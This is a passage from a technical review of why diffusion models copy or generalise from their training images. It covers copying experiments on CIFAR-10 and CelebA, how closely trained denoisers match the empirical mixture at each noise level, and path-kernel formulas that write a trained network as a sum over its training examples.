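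The two collapse levels are in different units, though. Suppose images with 3,072 pixel values had the same total variance as before, but spread evenly over 50 directions. The standard deviation along each direction would be √(3,072/50), or 7.8 times that of a pixel, and the collapse level would be 10.7 pixel standard deviations instead of 11.9. With 10 directions it would be 6.3. The inequality eˣ − 1 ≥ x, which *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) uses to bound the collapse time of models for several coupled kinds of data, implies that σ_c² is at most the total variance divided by 2 ln n, whatever k is. For 50,000 examples 2 ln n is about 22, and σ_c² falls well below this limit only if k is smaller than 22, so having 50 directions lowers the collapse level only slightly. The main gain from low dimension is that additional data lower the collapse level much more, since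 n has to grow exponentially with k instead of d.

Real data are also denser in some places than in others, so Merger and Goldt replace the single collapse level with a condition at each point x. Let p_in(x) be the probability that a new data point falls within a ball around x whose radius is set by the bandwidth. The ball then contains n · p_in(x) of the n training examples on average. Merger and Goldt prove that, when n grows exponentially with d, the kernel density estimate at x approaches a local average of the true density if this number grows, and vanishes if it shrinks to zero. In the second case, any probability near x is concentrated on isolated training examples, which the model memorises. The threshold is p_in(x) = 1/n, so one model can memorise in sparse regions and generalise in dense ones. If the data have several classes, the class that is densest around x determines the outcome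 there. The proof replaces the Gaussian bumps with uniform balls, which behave similarly in high dimensions because nearly all of a Gaussian's mass lies in a thin shell.

Merger and Goldt checked the qualitative prediction on networks trained for a million steps on subsets of 1,000 or more images from CIFAR-10 and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They generated 4,000 samples from each network and assigned each sample to its nearest training image. They measured sparsity as the average squared distance from a training image to its ten nearest neighbours. The networks copied images in sparse regions more often, and copying lasted longest there as the training set grew.

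The networks also copied more from classes whose images were more varied. Photographs of aeroplanes and ships, many with similar blue backgrounds, lie closer together than those of cars and trucks, and the networks copied them less. Portraits with hats, about 5% of CelebA, were more varied than those without, and the networks copied them more. In an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits, the networks copied the digits less.

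The one-third rule for detecting copies is more lenient around isolated images, which could explain part of this pattern. Merger and Goldt ran the same comparison with unseen test images instead of generated ones and found almost no dependence on sparsity. The geometry of the dataset alone therefore does not produce the trend, although an imperfect copy may still pass the test more easily if its original is isolated. They did not estimate p_in. Copying rose gradually with sparsity, not abruptly as the theory predicts, and they suspect that finite dimension smooths the transition.

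They did not test the role of low intrinsic dimension directly, but cite earlier results that the required sample size grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. Their theory measures neighbourhoods in pixel space, but a network may compare images in a learned representation with fewer dimensions, where a photograph that is isolated in pixel space could have many close neighbours.

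## How closely trained networks match the exact mixture

Researchers check how closely trained networks match the exact mixture by counting copies of training images among the generated images, or by giving the network and the empirical denoiser the same noisy input and comparing their outputs. The two methods can give different results, because a network may copy most of its training set while its outputs differ from the empirical denoiser's at many noise levels.

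### The largest dataset a network can memorise

In work first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Gu and colleagues define effective model memorisation as the largest number of training examples at which at least 90% of a model's samples count as copies. They estimate it by training the same network on subsets of increasing size and interpolating between the last subset above 90% and the first one below. They concede that the 90% threshold has no principled basis. Because copying increases with training time (discussed in a later section), they train their networks for 40,000 epochs (passes through the data), ten times as many as Karras and colleagues used.

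The default network is a U-Net, a convolutional design whose skip connections carry fine detail from early layers straight to late ones. On CIFAR-10 it memorises about 1,000 images. The share of generated images that are copies falls to 61% with 2,000 training images and to about 10% with 5,000.

| Set-up on CIFAR-10 | Largest dataset with 90% copies |
|---|---|
| Default: 32 × 32 pixels, width 128, 2 blocks per resolution | about 1,000 |
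| 16 × 16 pixels | slightly over 4,000 |
| 8 × 8 pixels | about 8,000 |
| Width 320 | about 5,000 |
| 12 blocks per resolution | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| 1,000 random class labels | at least 5,000 |

Trained networks copy less at high resolution, because they have more to store and a harder function to fit. The exact mixture, by contrast, collapses at a higher noise level when images have more pixels, which ought to favour copying.

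Widening a network raises the number of training images it can memorise much more than deepening it does. Gu and colleagues report 219 million parameters at width 320, and since size grows with the square of the width, the default network has about 35 million. At the largest training set each can memorise, the wider network has roughly 14 parameters per pixel value in the set, and the default network has roughly 11. The deepest network has 138 million parameters, or between 22 and 45 per pixel value, so the parameter count alone does not predict what a network can memorise. Classifiers need far fewer parameters to memorise their training data. Gu and colleagues point out that a classifier with under 25 million parameters can almost memorise the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, whereas a diffusion model with 56 million fails to memorise the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. A classifier only has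 to store one label per image, while a denoiser has to return thousands of pixel values across all the noised copies of each image.

Many diffusion models receive a class label along with the noisy image. When Gu and colleagues assigned these labels at random, copying surprisingly rose as much as with the true classes, and it rose further with the number of labels. With 5,000 images, 10% of samples were copies with a single label and over 90% with 1,000 random labels. When each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had its own label, more than 65% of samples were copies, compared with none without labels. This happens because, for a given label, the exact mixture has components only on the images with that label. With 1,000 labels and 5,000 images, there are about five components per label. With unique labels there is only one, so the best denoiser ignores the noisy input and returns the image with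 that label. That function is much easier to learn than a softmax over 50,000 images.

Some architectural details also greatly affect the share of copies. Two U-Nets that differ in features such as how they encode the noise level produced about 45% and over 90% copies when trained on the same 1,000 images. Removing all but one skip connection preserved these rates if the remaining one was at the highest resolution. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero during training, had little effect up to 0.001. At 0.05 it cut the share of copies from 92% to 14% with 1,000 images, and from 61% to almost nothing with 2,000.

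Gu and colleagues treat a high copy rate as a sign that a network approximates the theoretical optimum. Later work compared trained denoisers directly with the optimal one and found that nearly all of a network's samples can be copies of training data without the network coming close to that optimum.

### Error by noise level

On noised training images, networks agree with the exact mixture at low and high noise but depart from it in between. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) compares four networks trained on CIFAR-10, two U-Nets and two transformers, with the empirical denoiser for the same 50,000 images. It reports the mean squared difference over 10,000 noised training images at each of 150 noise levels σ from 0.01 to 100. The difference was large for σ between 0.3 and 10, peaking around 3, and small elsewhere.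 All the networks had errors of similar size, and their outputs at σ = 3 resembled one another but not the empirical denoiser's. Random failures of optimisation would not produce such similar errors, so Niedoba and colleagues attribute them to a bias that image networks share.

The agreement at low noise is weaker evidence than it looks. A function that returns its noisy input unchanged has a squared error of about σ² per pixel, which at σ = 0.1 is 0.01, compared with a pixel variance of 0.25. Yet its score is zero everywhere, while the empirical score is large. The error in the score is the denoiser's error divided by σ², so a difference too small to see in the denoised image can be a large error in the score.

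*On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues, 2025) studies flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the noisy input is (1 − t)z + tx₀ and the network predicts the velocity from noise to data. Dividing the input by t recovers the usual form with σ = (1 − t)/t. Bertrand and colleagues found that networks miss the exact velocity around t = 0.15, or σ = 5.7, and again close to t = 1. The second region appears because they measured error in the velocity, which is the denoiser's output minus the input, divided by 1 − t. A small denoising error therefore becomes a large velocity error as t approaches 1.

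They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 10 to 10,000 while keeping the same 34-million-parameter U-Net. With 10 images, the network closely matched the exact velocity, and the error grew with the size of the dataset. Between 500 and 3,000 images, the approximation was worse, but the networks still copied training images. Beyond about 3,000, the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image rose substantially.

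A network that copies its training images can still be far from the exact mixture. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on all 50,000, and compared both with the empirical denoiser for the 1,000 images. The first network copied in 92.2% of its samples and the second in none. To test the denoisers at individual noise levels, they added noise to unseen test images, denoised each in a single step, and applied the one-third rule to the output. The empirical denoiser returned copies almost every time below σ = 0.3. The copy rate of the network trained on 1,000 images peaked at about 26%, for σ between 1.1 and 5.3, and was almost zero at very low noise.

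To find out which noise levels produce the copies in full sampling runs, they let one network take over from the other within a range of levels. The table gives the share of copies among 256 samples.

| Noise levels handed to the other network | Mainly the network trained on 1,000 images | Mainly the network trained on 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0.0% |
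| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0.0% |

Only the middle range of noise levels determines whether a sample is new or a copy of a training image. Bertrand and colleagues narrowed this range with a similar experiment on networks that generate new images. They followed the exact velocity from pure noise down to a chosen level, then switched to the trained network. Switching at σ = 4 gave samples as far from the training images as the network's own, but switching at σ = 1.5 gave almost exactly the training images that the exact mixture would have produced. The image is already fixed by σ = 1.5, so the network cannot make it new at lower noise.

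Dodson and colleagues explain the special role of intermediate noise levels with two quantities. The first is the largest softmax weight for a noised training image, averaged over the training set. It is close to 1 when the best denoiser returns a single training example. The second, coverage, is the probability that a noised unseen image falls in the thin shell, of radius about σ√d around some training image, that contains nearly all of that image's noised copies. At low noise the weights are concentrated but coverage is poor, so training hardly constrains the denoiser on noised unseen images. At high noise coverage is good, but many training images share the weight, so the target is not a copy of any one of them. Copying is most likely at intermediate noise, where both quantities are high.

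They also prove that at high noise the best denoiser approaches the Wiener filter, which depends only on the mean and covariance of the data. This explains why all networks agree at high noise, since a large dataset has nearly the same mean and covariance as the distribution it came from.

This explanation suggests skipping the dangerous noise levels during training. For 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, leaving out σ between 1 and 5 reduced the share of copies from 78.8% to 0.7% and improved FID from 3.72 to 2.35. For 1,024 greyscale portraits from CelebA, leaving out the dangerous levels plus some margin reduced the share of copies from 75% to 9%. Both networks still had to produce outputs at the missing levels when sampling, presumably by interpolating from the levels on either side.

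Networks that generate new images also move towards the mixture in this range. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) measured the gap between the denoising errors on unseen validation images and on training images, as a fraction of the training error. The true denoiser would have almost no such gap on a large dataset. In widely used models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gap was largest at intermediate noise and grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. With long enough training, the validation error began to rise while the training error was still falling. A denoiser can therefore begin to overfit without the model producing visible copies.

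### Underfitting away from the training shells

These comparisons mostly use noised training images, but a sampler visits other points. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases. The supervision region is the union of the thin shells around the training images, where nearly all training inputs fall. Everything else is the extrapolation region. For ImageNet images in the compressed form that many generators use, the shells overlap only when the noise is strong. At lower noise levels, the empirical score inside each shell therefore points to that shell's centre.

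Song and colleagues measured how far an input lies from the shells by dividing its distance to each training image by σ√d and taking the ratio closest to 1. This ratio stayed very near 1 for noised training images, but rose above 1 within the first few steps for sampling inputs. The sampler therefore leaves the region where training provides targets, and depends on extrapolation for the rest of the run. Kaiser and Kollmann found that, in the feature space of an image-recognition network, a model's predictions during sampling form a separate group from its predictions for noised training or validation images.

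Song and colleagues then compared four sizes of one transformer with the empirical score inside and outside the shells. Larger models were closer to it inside and further from it outside. The researchers call this selective underfitting, whereas the common view is that networks smooth the empirical score everywhere. Niedoba and colleagues observed the same pattern in CIFAR-10 networks. On noised training images, the networks agree with the empirical denoiser at low noise, but on inputs from a sampling run they depart from it at every noise level below about σ = 3.3.

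Song and colleagues also added noise to a training image and had the largest model denoise it. The model returned the original image except at the strongest noise levels, and they interpret this as memorisation inside the shells. At low noise this is weak evidence, because any good denoiser would restore the picture. Exact recovery suggests memorisation only when the noise is high enough that many different pictures would fit the input.

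The two regions also explain why classifier-free guidance has an effect. This standard technique exaggerates the difference between a model's score with a class label and its score without one. On noised training images the two empirical scores are nearly identical, because the source image has almost all the weight in both mixtures. If networks had learned these scores everywhere, guidance would do nothing. But the learned scores differ substantially during sampling. Training with a label provides targets only in the shells of that class, while training without one provides them in all shells, so the network extrapolates differently in the two cases.

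Song and colleagues trained networks to match the empirical score of a fixed subset of ImageNet, and varied the images used to make the noisy inputs. When these images came from the same subset, the networks generated new images. When they came from a much larger set that contained the subset, the same networks began to copy. The networks could therefore represent the empirical score well enough to copy, but ordinary training lacked the inputs that would have forced them to learn it between the shells where noisy training images concentrate.

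The extrapolation also affects image quality. Song and colleagues studied REPA, a method that aligns a network's internal features with those of a pretrained image encoder and greatly improves FID. REPA hardly changed the score inside the shells but changed it considerably outside them. Convolutional networks also reached a better FID than transformers at the same training loss, although transformers lowered the loss with much less computation. Training loss alone therefore does not predict what a network does away from its training inputs. Song and colleagues leave open how the network produces its scores there.

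### Network size and the empirical score

Capacity still limits how much of the mixture a network can represent. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* proves that, for data with a smooth density, a simple feedforward network can approximate the empirical score of n examples to accuracy ε with a number of parameters proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors. Approximating the true score to the same accuracy takes about ε^(−d/2β) parameters regardless of n, where β measures the smoothness of the density.

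The theorem gives network sizes that are sufficient, but does not prove that smaller networks fail. The bound for the true score is also very large. For d = 3,072, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10⁷⁶⁸ parameters, far more than the bound for any real training set. The true score has the smaller bound only if n grows while d and ε stay fixed. The bound probably overstates the difficulty of learning the score of real images, because they have structure that a general smooth density lacks and that the theorem does not use.

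The paper's argument about steepness is more useful for images. The score of the exact mixture can change as fast as 1/σ⁴ between two training examples. In the two-point problem, its slope at zero is 1/σ⁴ − 1/σ², or 9,900 at σ = 0.1, while the score of a standard Gaussian is never steeper than 1. Weight decay limits how steep a network's function can be, which fits the sharp drop in copying that Gu and colleagues found. In the paper's experiments on a mixture of eight Gaussians, strong weight decay reduced copying with 3,200 samples but made the model worse with 10,000, when there was little copying to prevent.

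Fitting the mixture lowers the training loss even for a model too small to store every example. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, work out when this happens in a setting where the true distribution is known. The data are N samples from K well-separated Gaussian clusters of width σ★ in d dimensions. The model is also a Gaussian mixture, and gradient descent adjusts the centres and shared width of its M components. It can represent the true distribution when M = K and the exact mixture on the training data when M = N.

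Buchanan and colleagues compare two candidate solutions. One is the true denoiser, which treats each noised example as a draw from its cluster. In the present notation, its loss exceeds the minimum by about

dσ★²σ²/(σ★² + σ²),

the uncertainty about a point in the cluster after seeing its noised copy. The other candidate stores M training examples exactly and ignores the rest. It makes almost no error on the stored ones, and its excess loss is about

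C(1 − M/N)dσ★²,

with C between 1 and 2. As M grows, the second loss falls and eventually drops below the first. If C is 1 and training uses only the noise level σ = σ★/2, the two are equal at M = 0.8N. A model that can store 80% of its training set then has a lower loss if it copies those examples than if it learns the true distribution. The crossover is proportional to N for any fixed weighting of the noise levels.

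As expected, samples from the models Buchanan and colleagues trained changed from new points to copies over a narrow range of M, and at least half were copies from about M = 0.8N onwards. To predict this point, they fitted the weighting of the noise levels to a set of trained models, and the prediction was accurate to within one or two components on held-out settings. The theory predicts that the change happens at a fixed proportion of N, but it does not predict the value 0.8, because the weighting was fitted. The models are Gaussian mixtures, which can store an example in a single component, so the fraction does not apply to neural networks. The comparison of losses may still apply, since a large network trained on few images could also either copy them or generate new ones.

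### The dispute over noisy training targets

Besides limited capacity and extrapolation, the randomness of the training targets may explain departures from the mixture, as Vastola (2025) argues in *Generalization Through Variance*. As in Vincent's equivalence, the target for each noisy input x is the score of a single bump, which equals the empirical score only on average. The covariance of the target given x is the covariance of the clean image given x, divided by σ⁴. It is largest in the gaps between training examples, where several of them could have produced x. In the two-point problem, the variance at the midpoint is 1/σ⁴, or 10,000 at σ = 0.1.

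Vastola argues that a network trained on finitely many noisy targets makes random errors, which are larger where the targets vary more. Vastola calculates the distribution that a typical model generates by averaging over many possible training runs. If the score estimates are right on average, this distribution is the same as the one produced by following the exact flow with extra random noise, whose strength depends on the covariance of the errors. The extra noise pushes samples into the gaps between nearby training examples, so they are not just copies. Vastola does this calculation for a toy sampler that draws a new random target at each step, for models linear in a fixed set of features, and for very wide networks whose neural tangent kernel stays fixed. The calculation neglects most of the learning dynamics, and Vastola also lists the noise process, the architecture, the model's capacity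 and the dataset's structure among the factors that affect generalisation.

Whether the mechanism matters for images depends on how often training inputs fall in the gaps. In the two-point problem at σ = 0.1, the target is appreciably uncertain only within 0.023 of the midpoint, and fewer than one noised training example in 10²² lands there. According to the 2026 survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, the variance of the target given x grows like k/σ² as the noise falls if the data are spread over a k-dimensional surface, but vanishes for a finite training set. Training on a finite set can therefore be practically free of noise in its targets at low σ.

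Bertrand and colleagues measured how noisy the targets are in practice. For 256 noised CIFAR-10 images at each time t, they computed the cosine between the exact velocity and the single-image target. In two-dimensional toy data the two agree only late in the process. For CIFAR-10 they were already almost parallel before t = 0.2, while the noise level σ was still above 4. Below that noise level, the random single-image target usually used in training is practically the same as the exact velocity, so a network has little randomness left to benefit from.

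They then removed most of the remaining randomness by replacing the single-image target for each noisy input with a softmax-weighted average over M images, always including the one that produced the input. They prove that this target has the same minimiser as the usual one and lower variance. They trained networks with M = 128, 256 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels, and compared them with standard flow matching, measuring FID against both training and test images with two feature networks. The less random targets never made the results worse, and FID improved slightly but steadily as M grew. If the networks had needed noisy targets to generalise, FID should have worsened.

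Averaging over 1,000 of 50,000 images still leaves some noise at high σ, where many images share the weight, and the FID scores do not prove that the samples were new. The subset experiment by Song and colleagues helps with both problems. Their networks learned the complete empirical score of the chosen subset, with no randomness in the target, and the researchers counted copies directly. When the noisy inputs came from the same subset, the networks still generated new images.

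The two experiments show that image models of this kind can generalise without target noise. They do not refute Vastola's calculation for data in few dimensions, or for datasets so dense that the shells of neighbouring examples overlap at the noise levels that matter. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that generalisation arises when a network of limited capacity fails to fit the exact velocity, but they have not characterised the velocity it learns instead, particularly away from the paths of the exact flow.

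## Writing a trained network as a sum over training examples: the path kernel

The training loss hardly constrains a denoiser between the shells of noised training images, but training still changes its outputs there because every output depends on the same parameters. Domingos traced these changes back to the training examples with a formula that follows from the chain rule in a few lines.

### The chain rule under gradient flow

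Take a model f(x; θ) that outputs a single number, training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ, and the loss

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss. For infinitely small steps this becomes gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where t is training time, not noise level, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Write rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ for the residual on example i. Then

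dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ; θ).

By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x; θ) · dθ/dt, so

df(x; θ)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ(t), with Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θₜ) · ∇f(x′; θₜ).

Integrating from the start of training to time T gives the formula:

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) − (1/n) Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ(t) dt.

Suppose the output at xᵢ is too low. Training raises it, and also raises the output at x if the same parameter changes increase both. The dot product Kₜ measures this shared effect. When the two gradients are perpendicular, correcting the output at xᵢ leaves the output at x unchanged, and when Kₜ is negative, the output at x falls.

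Domingos then rewrites the result to look like a kernel machine. Integrating Kₜ(x, xᵢ) over training gives the path kernel K(x, xᵢ), and its coefficient is −1/n times the average residual of example i, weighted by Kₜ. Because this average depends on x, so does the coefficient. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) notes that such a model can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Computing the average also requires dividing by K(x, xᵢ), which may be zero if Kₜ(x, xᵢ) changes sign during training, even though the example had an effect. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, prefer to leave the result as an integral, and note that only the rate of change of the output is exactly a kernel machine at each moment.

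### The neural tangent kernel

The gradient kernel normally changes as the parameters move. The neural tangent kernel is the same dot product at one set of parameters, and the formula simplifies greatly if this kernel stays fixed throughout training. Let K be the n × n matrix of its values between training examples. The vector of residuals then obeys dr/dt = −Kr/n, and its component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ decays as exp(−λt/n). If K is invertible and training runs to convergence, the integral gives

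f(x; θ_∞) = f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with a = K⁻¹(y − f₀),

where f₀ holds the initial outputs on the training examples. The coefficients no longer depend on x, so this is an ordinary kernel machine. The coefficients 0.36, 2.71 and 6.97 in the earlier three-point example come from the same equation, with a Gaussian kernel and initial outputs of zero.

The kernel stays nearly fixed in very wide networks with a suitable random initialisation. According to Morel (2026), in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, the output of such a network with width m differs from its linear approximation around the starting parameters by an amount of order 1/m. Each parameter barely moves, but together the small changes are enough to fit the data. Networks of practical size are not in this regime. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that these networks outperform their fixed-kernel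 counterparts by substantial margins, so changes in the kernel affect what they learn.

### Finite steps and common optimisers

Real training takes finite steps, each based on a random batch of examples. Courtois and colleagues show that when each finite step uses the full training set, the formula's error is of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. For a fixed training time, this error shrinks in proportion to the learning rate η.

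Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove the error. During each training step, the gradients of the training examples stay fixed at their starting values while the parameters move in a straight line. Averaging the gradient at x along that line makes the sum over examples exact for any step size. They found that gradient flow is a poor approximation at practical step sizes. They also use a stricter definition of a kernel machine, in which the kernel is symmetric and positive semi-definite and the coefficients do not depend on x. Their reduction to a single kernel machine requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs to stay constant throughout training. This holds for classifiers with cross-entropy loss if the outputs are log probabilities, but a denoiser's residuals change as it learns. For a diffusion model,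 their result therefore gives a separate kernel machine for each training step.

For the optimisers that engineers use, Guo and colleagues approximate the sequence of parameter values by a continuous random process and average the network's output over the random choice of batches. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the formula has the same form, with the gradient kernel evaluated along the random path.

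Momentum moves the parameters along a running sum of past gradients, with older ones counting less. The kernel then takes the inner product of the network's gradient at x at time t and its gradient at xᵢ at an earlier time s, and multiplies it by exp(−μ(t − s)), where μ = (1 − β)/η and β is the momentum setting. Each step advances training time by η, so with β = 0.9 the influence of a past residual falls by a factor of e every ten steps.

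RMSprop divides the step in each parameter by a running root-mean-square of that parameter's gradient. The kernel becomes

Σⱼ ∂ⱼf(x) ∂ⱼf(x′) / Pⱼ,

where ∂ⱼ is the derivative with respect to parameter j and Pⱼ is its root-mean-square plus a small constant. (The theorem as printed omits the square root, but the paper's appendix includes it.) Parameters with large gradients in the past therefore count for less.

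Adam, the usual optimiser for diffusion models, combines both changes. Its error is proportional to √η, whereas the error for the other three optimisers is proportional to η. The proof for Adam also assumes that 1 − β₁, the weight on the newest gradient in its running average, shrinks with the learning rate, but engineers usually keep β₁ near 0.9. All four theorems require the network to be smooth in its parameters, which excludes ReLU activations but allows smooth ones such as GELU.

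*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives the next terms, leaving an error proportional to η². For plain gradient descent, the correction is η/2 times another sum over training examples, with kernel ∇f(x)ᵀH∇f(xᵢ). Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so directions where the loss curves sharply count for more. Random batches add a term that combines the curvature of the model's output with the covariance of the batch gradients. This term grows as the batches get smaller, and it does not weight residuals by a kernel.

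They tested the corrections on a tanh network with eight hidden units, trained on 20 points of a one-dimensional curve. The formula's error fell in proportion to η without the curvature term and in proportion to η² with it. The same scaling held at inputs outside the training range, although the errors there were larger. Runs with random batches followed the same trends with more scatter.

A single run's output can differ from the average by more than these corrections. The paper's bound on this difference is proportional to √η. In a test with 800 training points and 20 runs for each batch size, the spread between runs shrank steadily as the batch grew from 4 to 800.

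### The formula for a denoiser

A denoiser outputs a whole image, so its kernel is a matrix. Courtois and colleagues derive this kernel as J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, where J contains the gradients of all the outputs, and it multiplies the vector of residuals. For 32 × 32 colour images, the matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Each entry describes how a correction to one pixel value at x′ affects a pixel value at x.

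Guo and colleagues apply their SGD theorem to a network ẑ that predicts the noise. Let the training set contain n images at M noise levels, with noisy inputs xᵢⱼ and noise vectors zᵢⱼ. Then

E[ẑ(x, σ; θ_T)] = ẑ(x, σ; θ₀) − (2/nM) Σⱼ Σᵢ E ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ((x, σ), (xᵢⱼ, σⱼ)) (ẑ(xᵢⱼ, σⱼ; θₜ) − zᵢⱼ) dt,

up to an error proportional to η. The paper and Morel's slides both print the length ‖ẑ − z‖ in place of the vector ẑ − z. The squared loss requires the vector, because the length has no sign or direction and could not tell whether a pixel should become brighter or darker.

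Each training image contributes through all its noised copies, at every noise level. Guo and colleagues argue that the contributions to the output at σ come mainly from nearby noise levels, because the network receives similar encodings for similar levels, and they expect similar encodings to produce similar gradients. They did not measure this or test any diffusion model. Some influence must reach further, since the networks that Dodson and colleagues trained without the noise levels between 1 and 5 still generated good images, and the middle of that gap is more than a factor of two from the nearest trained level.

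### Gradient similarity and distance

The Gaussian kernel of the exact mixture depends only on σ and the distance between two inputs, whereas the gradient kernel depends on the network. In Domingos's sine-wave example, the model's gradients are similar at the wave's maxima, however far apart they are. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on a square wave and found that inputs close together but on opposite sides of a jump had dissimilar gradients.

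The softmax weights of the exact mixture are positive and sum to one, whereas the kernel and residuals in the path-kernel formula can be negative and are not normalised. The Gaussian kernel is also fixed before training by σ alone, while the gradient kernel depends on how the parameters change during training.

The exact mixture collapses onto single examples because its kernel narrows as σ falls, but the gradient kernel need not narrow in the same way.

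### Two denoisers trained on −1 and +1

In the earlier example with training points −1 and +1, suppose there is a single noise level σ and the denoiser is linear, D(x) = ax, with a as its only parameter. The gradient of D with respect to a is x, so the kernel is xx′ throughout training. The kernel is negative when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of zero, and its magnitude grows with their distance from zero. Courtois and colleagues note that for linear regression the formula is exact at any step size, because the kernel does not depend on the parameters.

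Averaged over the two points and the noise, half the squared error is

L(a) = ½[(a − 1)² + σ²a²].

Gradient flow gives da/dt = 1 − (1 + σ²)a, and starting from a = 0,

a(t) = (1 − exp(−(1 + σ²)t)) / (1 + σ²).

Training therefore leads to a = 1/(1 + σ²), which makes D the Wiener filter, the best denoiser for standard Gaussian data. Its score, −x/(1 + σ²), is that of a single Gaussian with variance 1 + σ². A sampler that uses this denoiser at every noise level follows dx/dσ = σx/(1 + σ²), which smoothly shrinks the starting noise to a sample from a standard Gaussian, so the model copies neither training point.

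The formula still writes the output as a sum over the two points. The contribution of xᵢ is

(x/2) ∫ E_z[(xᵢ + σz)(xᵢ − a(xᵢ + σz))] dt.

The average over z is 1 − (1 + σ²)a for both points, and its integral over training is 1/(1 + σ²). So each point contributes x/(2(1 + σ²)), half of the output.

Now suppose the denoiser is D(x) = tanh(bx) instead of linear, and b is trained from zero. While b is below 1/σ², the output is closer to zero than the empirical denoiser tanh(x/σ²) at every x ≠ 0, so training increases b until it reaches 1/σ². The model then equals the empirical denoiser, and its samples are copies of −1 or +1. By symmetry, each training point again contributes half of the output. In the table, sech² stands for 1 − tanh².

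| | Linear denoiser ax | Denoiser tanh(bx) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter after training | a = 1/(1 + σ²) | b = 1/σ² |
| Gradient kernel | xx′ | xx′ sech²(bx) sech²(bx′) |
| Output at x = 0.2, σ = 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Contribution of each training point | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Samples | standard Gaussian | −1 or +1 |

At x = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, the softmax gives the point at +1 a weight of 0.99. The path-kernel formula instead attributes half of the output to each point, even for the model whose output is the softmax average. Its contributions measure how much each example moved the parameters, not how closely the output resembles each example.

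The linear denoiser also keeps almost nothing of its training set. For data with mean square m, training leads to a = m/(m + σ²), so every training set with the same mean square produces the same model, and no one could recover the points from it. Domingos's description of a network's weights as a superposition of the training examples is accurate here, but the superposition is a single number.

Whether the linear model has generalised depends on the true distribution. Its samples are new in either case, but they are faithful if the two points came from a standard Gaussian and wrong if only −1 and +1 can occur.

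### A formula that holds for every model

As Courtois and colleagues stress, the formula holds for any differentiable model trained by gradient descent. This includes both denoisers that copy training images and those that don't, so the existence of the sum cannot explain why a network generates new images. A model of this form need not reproduce its training examples, although Domingos calls kernel machines a method that "simply memorizes the data".

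Courtois and colleagues found a similar contrast in larger networks. They trained a U-Net to fill in a shape from its outline, a task that a simple counting rule solves exactly. The U-Net reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in training, but on a more complex shape its answer overlapped the correct one by only 51%. For a one-dimensional version of the task, they designed a small convolutional network that can represent the exact rule. Trained on strings of 128 digits with ten ones, it had an error of 10⁻⁷ on strings with twenty ones. With too few channels, or a slight change to the architecture, training no longer found the rule. The path-kernel sum has the same form whether or not the network learned the rule.

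Despite this objection, the kernel is informative because it differs between models and researchers can measure it. In the two-point example, whether the model copies depends entirely on whether its kernel is xx′ or xx′ sech²(bx) sech²(bx′). Measuring the kernel is feasible for small networks. Bell and colleagues computed each training example's exact contribution for classifiers, including small convolutional ones for images, and reproduced the networks' outputs to machine precision.

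### Measured kernels

Guo and colleagues measured the gradient kernel of several small networks, dividing it by the lengths of the two gradients so that 1 means they are parallel. In one task, a network separated points on a circle from points inside it. During training, the normalised kernel between the circle's centre and another point inside rose to nearly 1. Between the centre and points on or beyond the circle, it fell towards zero and sometimes became negative. All four optimisers produced this pattern, and momentum produced it fastest. For a point near the boundary, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance came from both classes, while most of the 100 nearest by the trained kernel shared that point's class.

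The same thing happened with images. For 100 handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, the kernel had no clear class structure before training. After training, it was high for pairs of images in the same class and close to zero for pairs in different classes. These networks were classifiers, which have the same target for every image in a class. Because a denoiser's target is different for every image, these results do not show which images its kernel would group together.

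A learned kernel can also link inputs to distant training points. Bell and colleagues found that a small classifier made confident predictions in regions far from all its training data, where a Gaussian density estimate would assign almost no probability.

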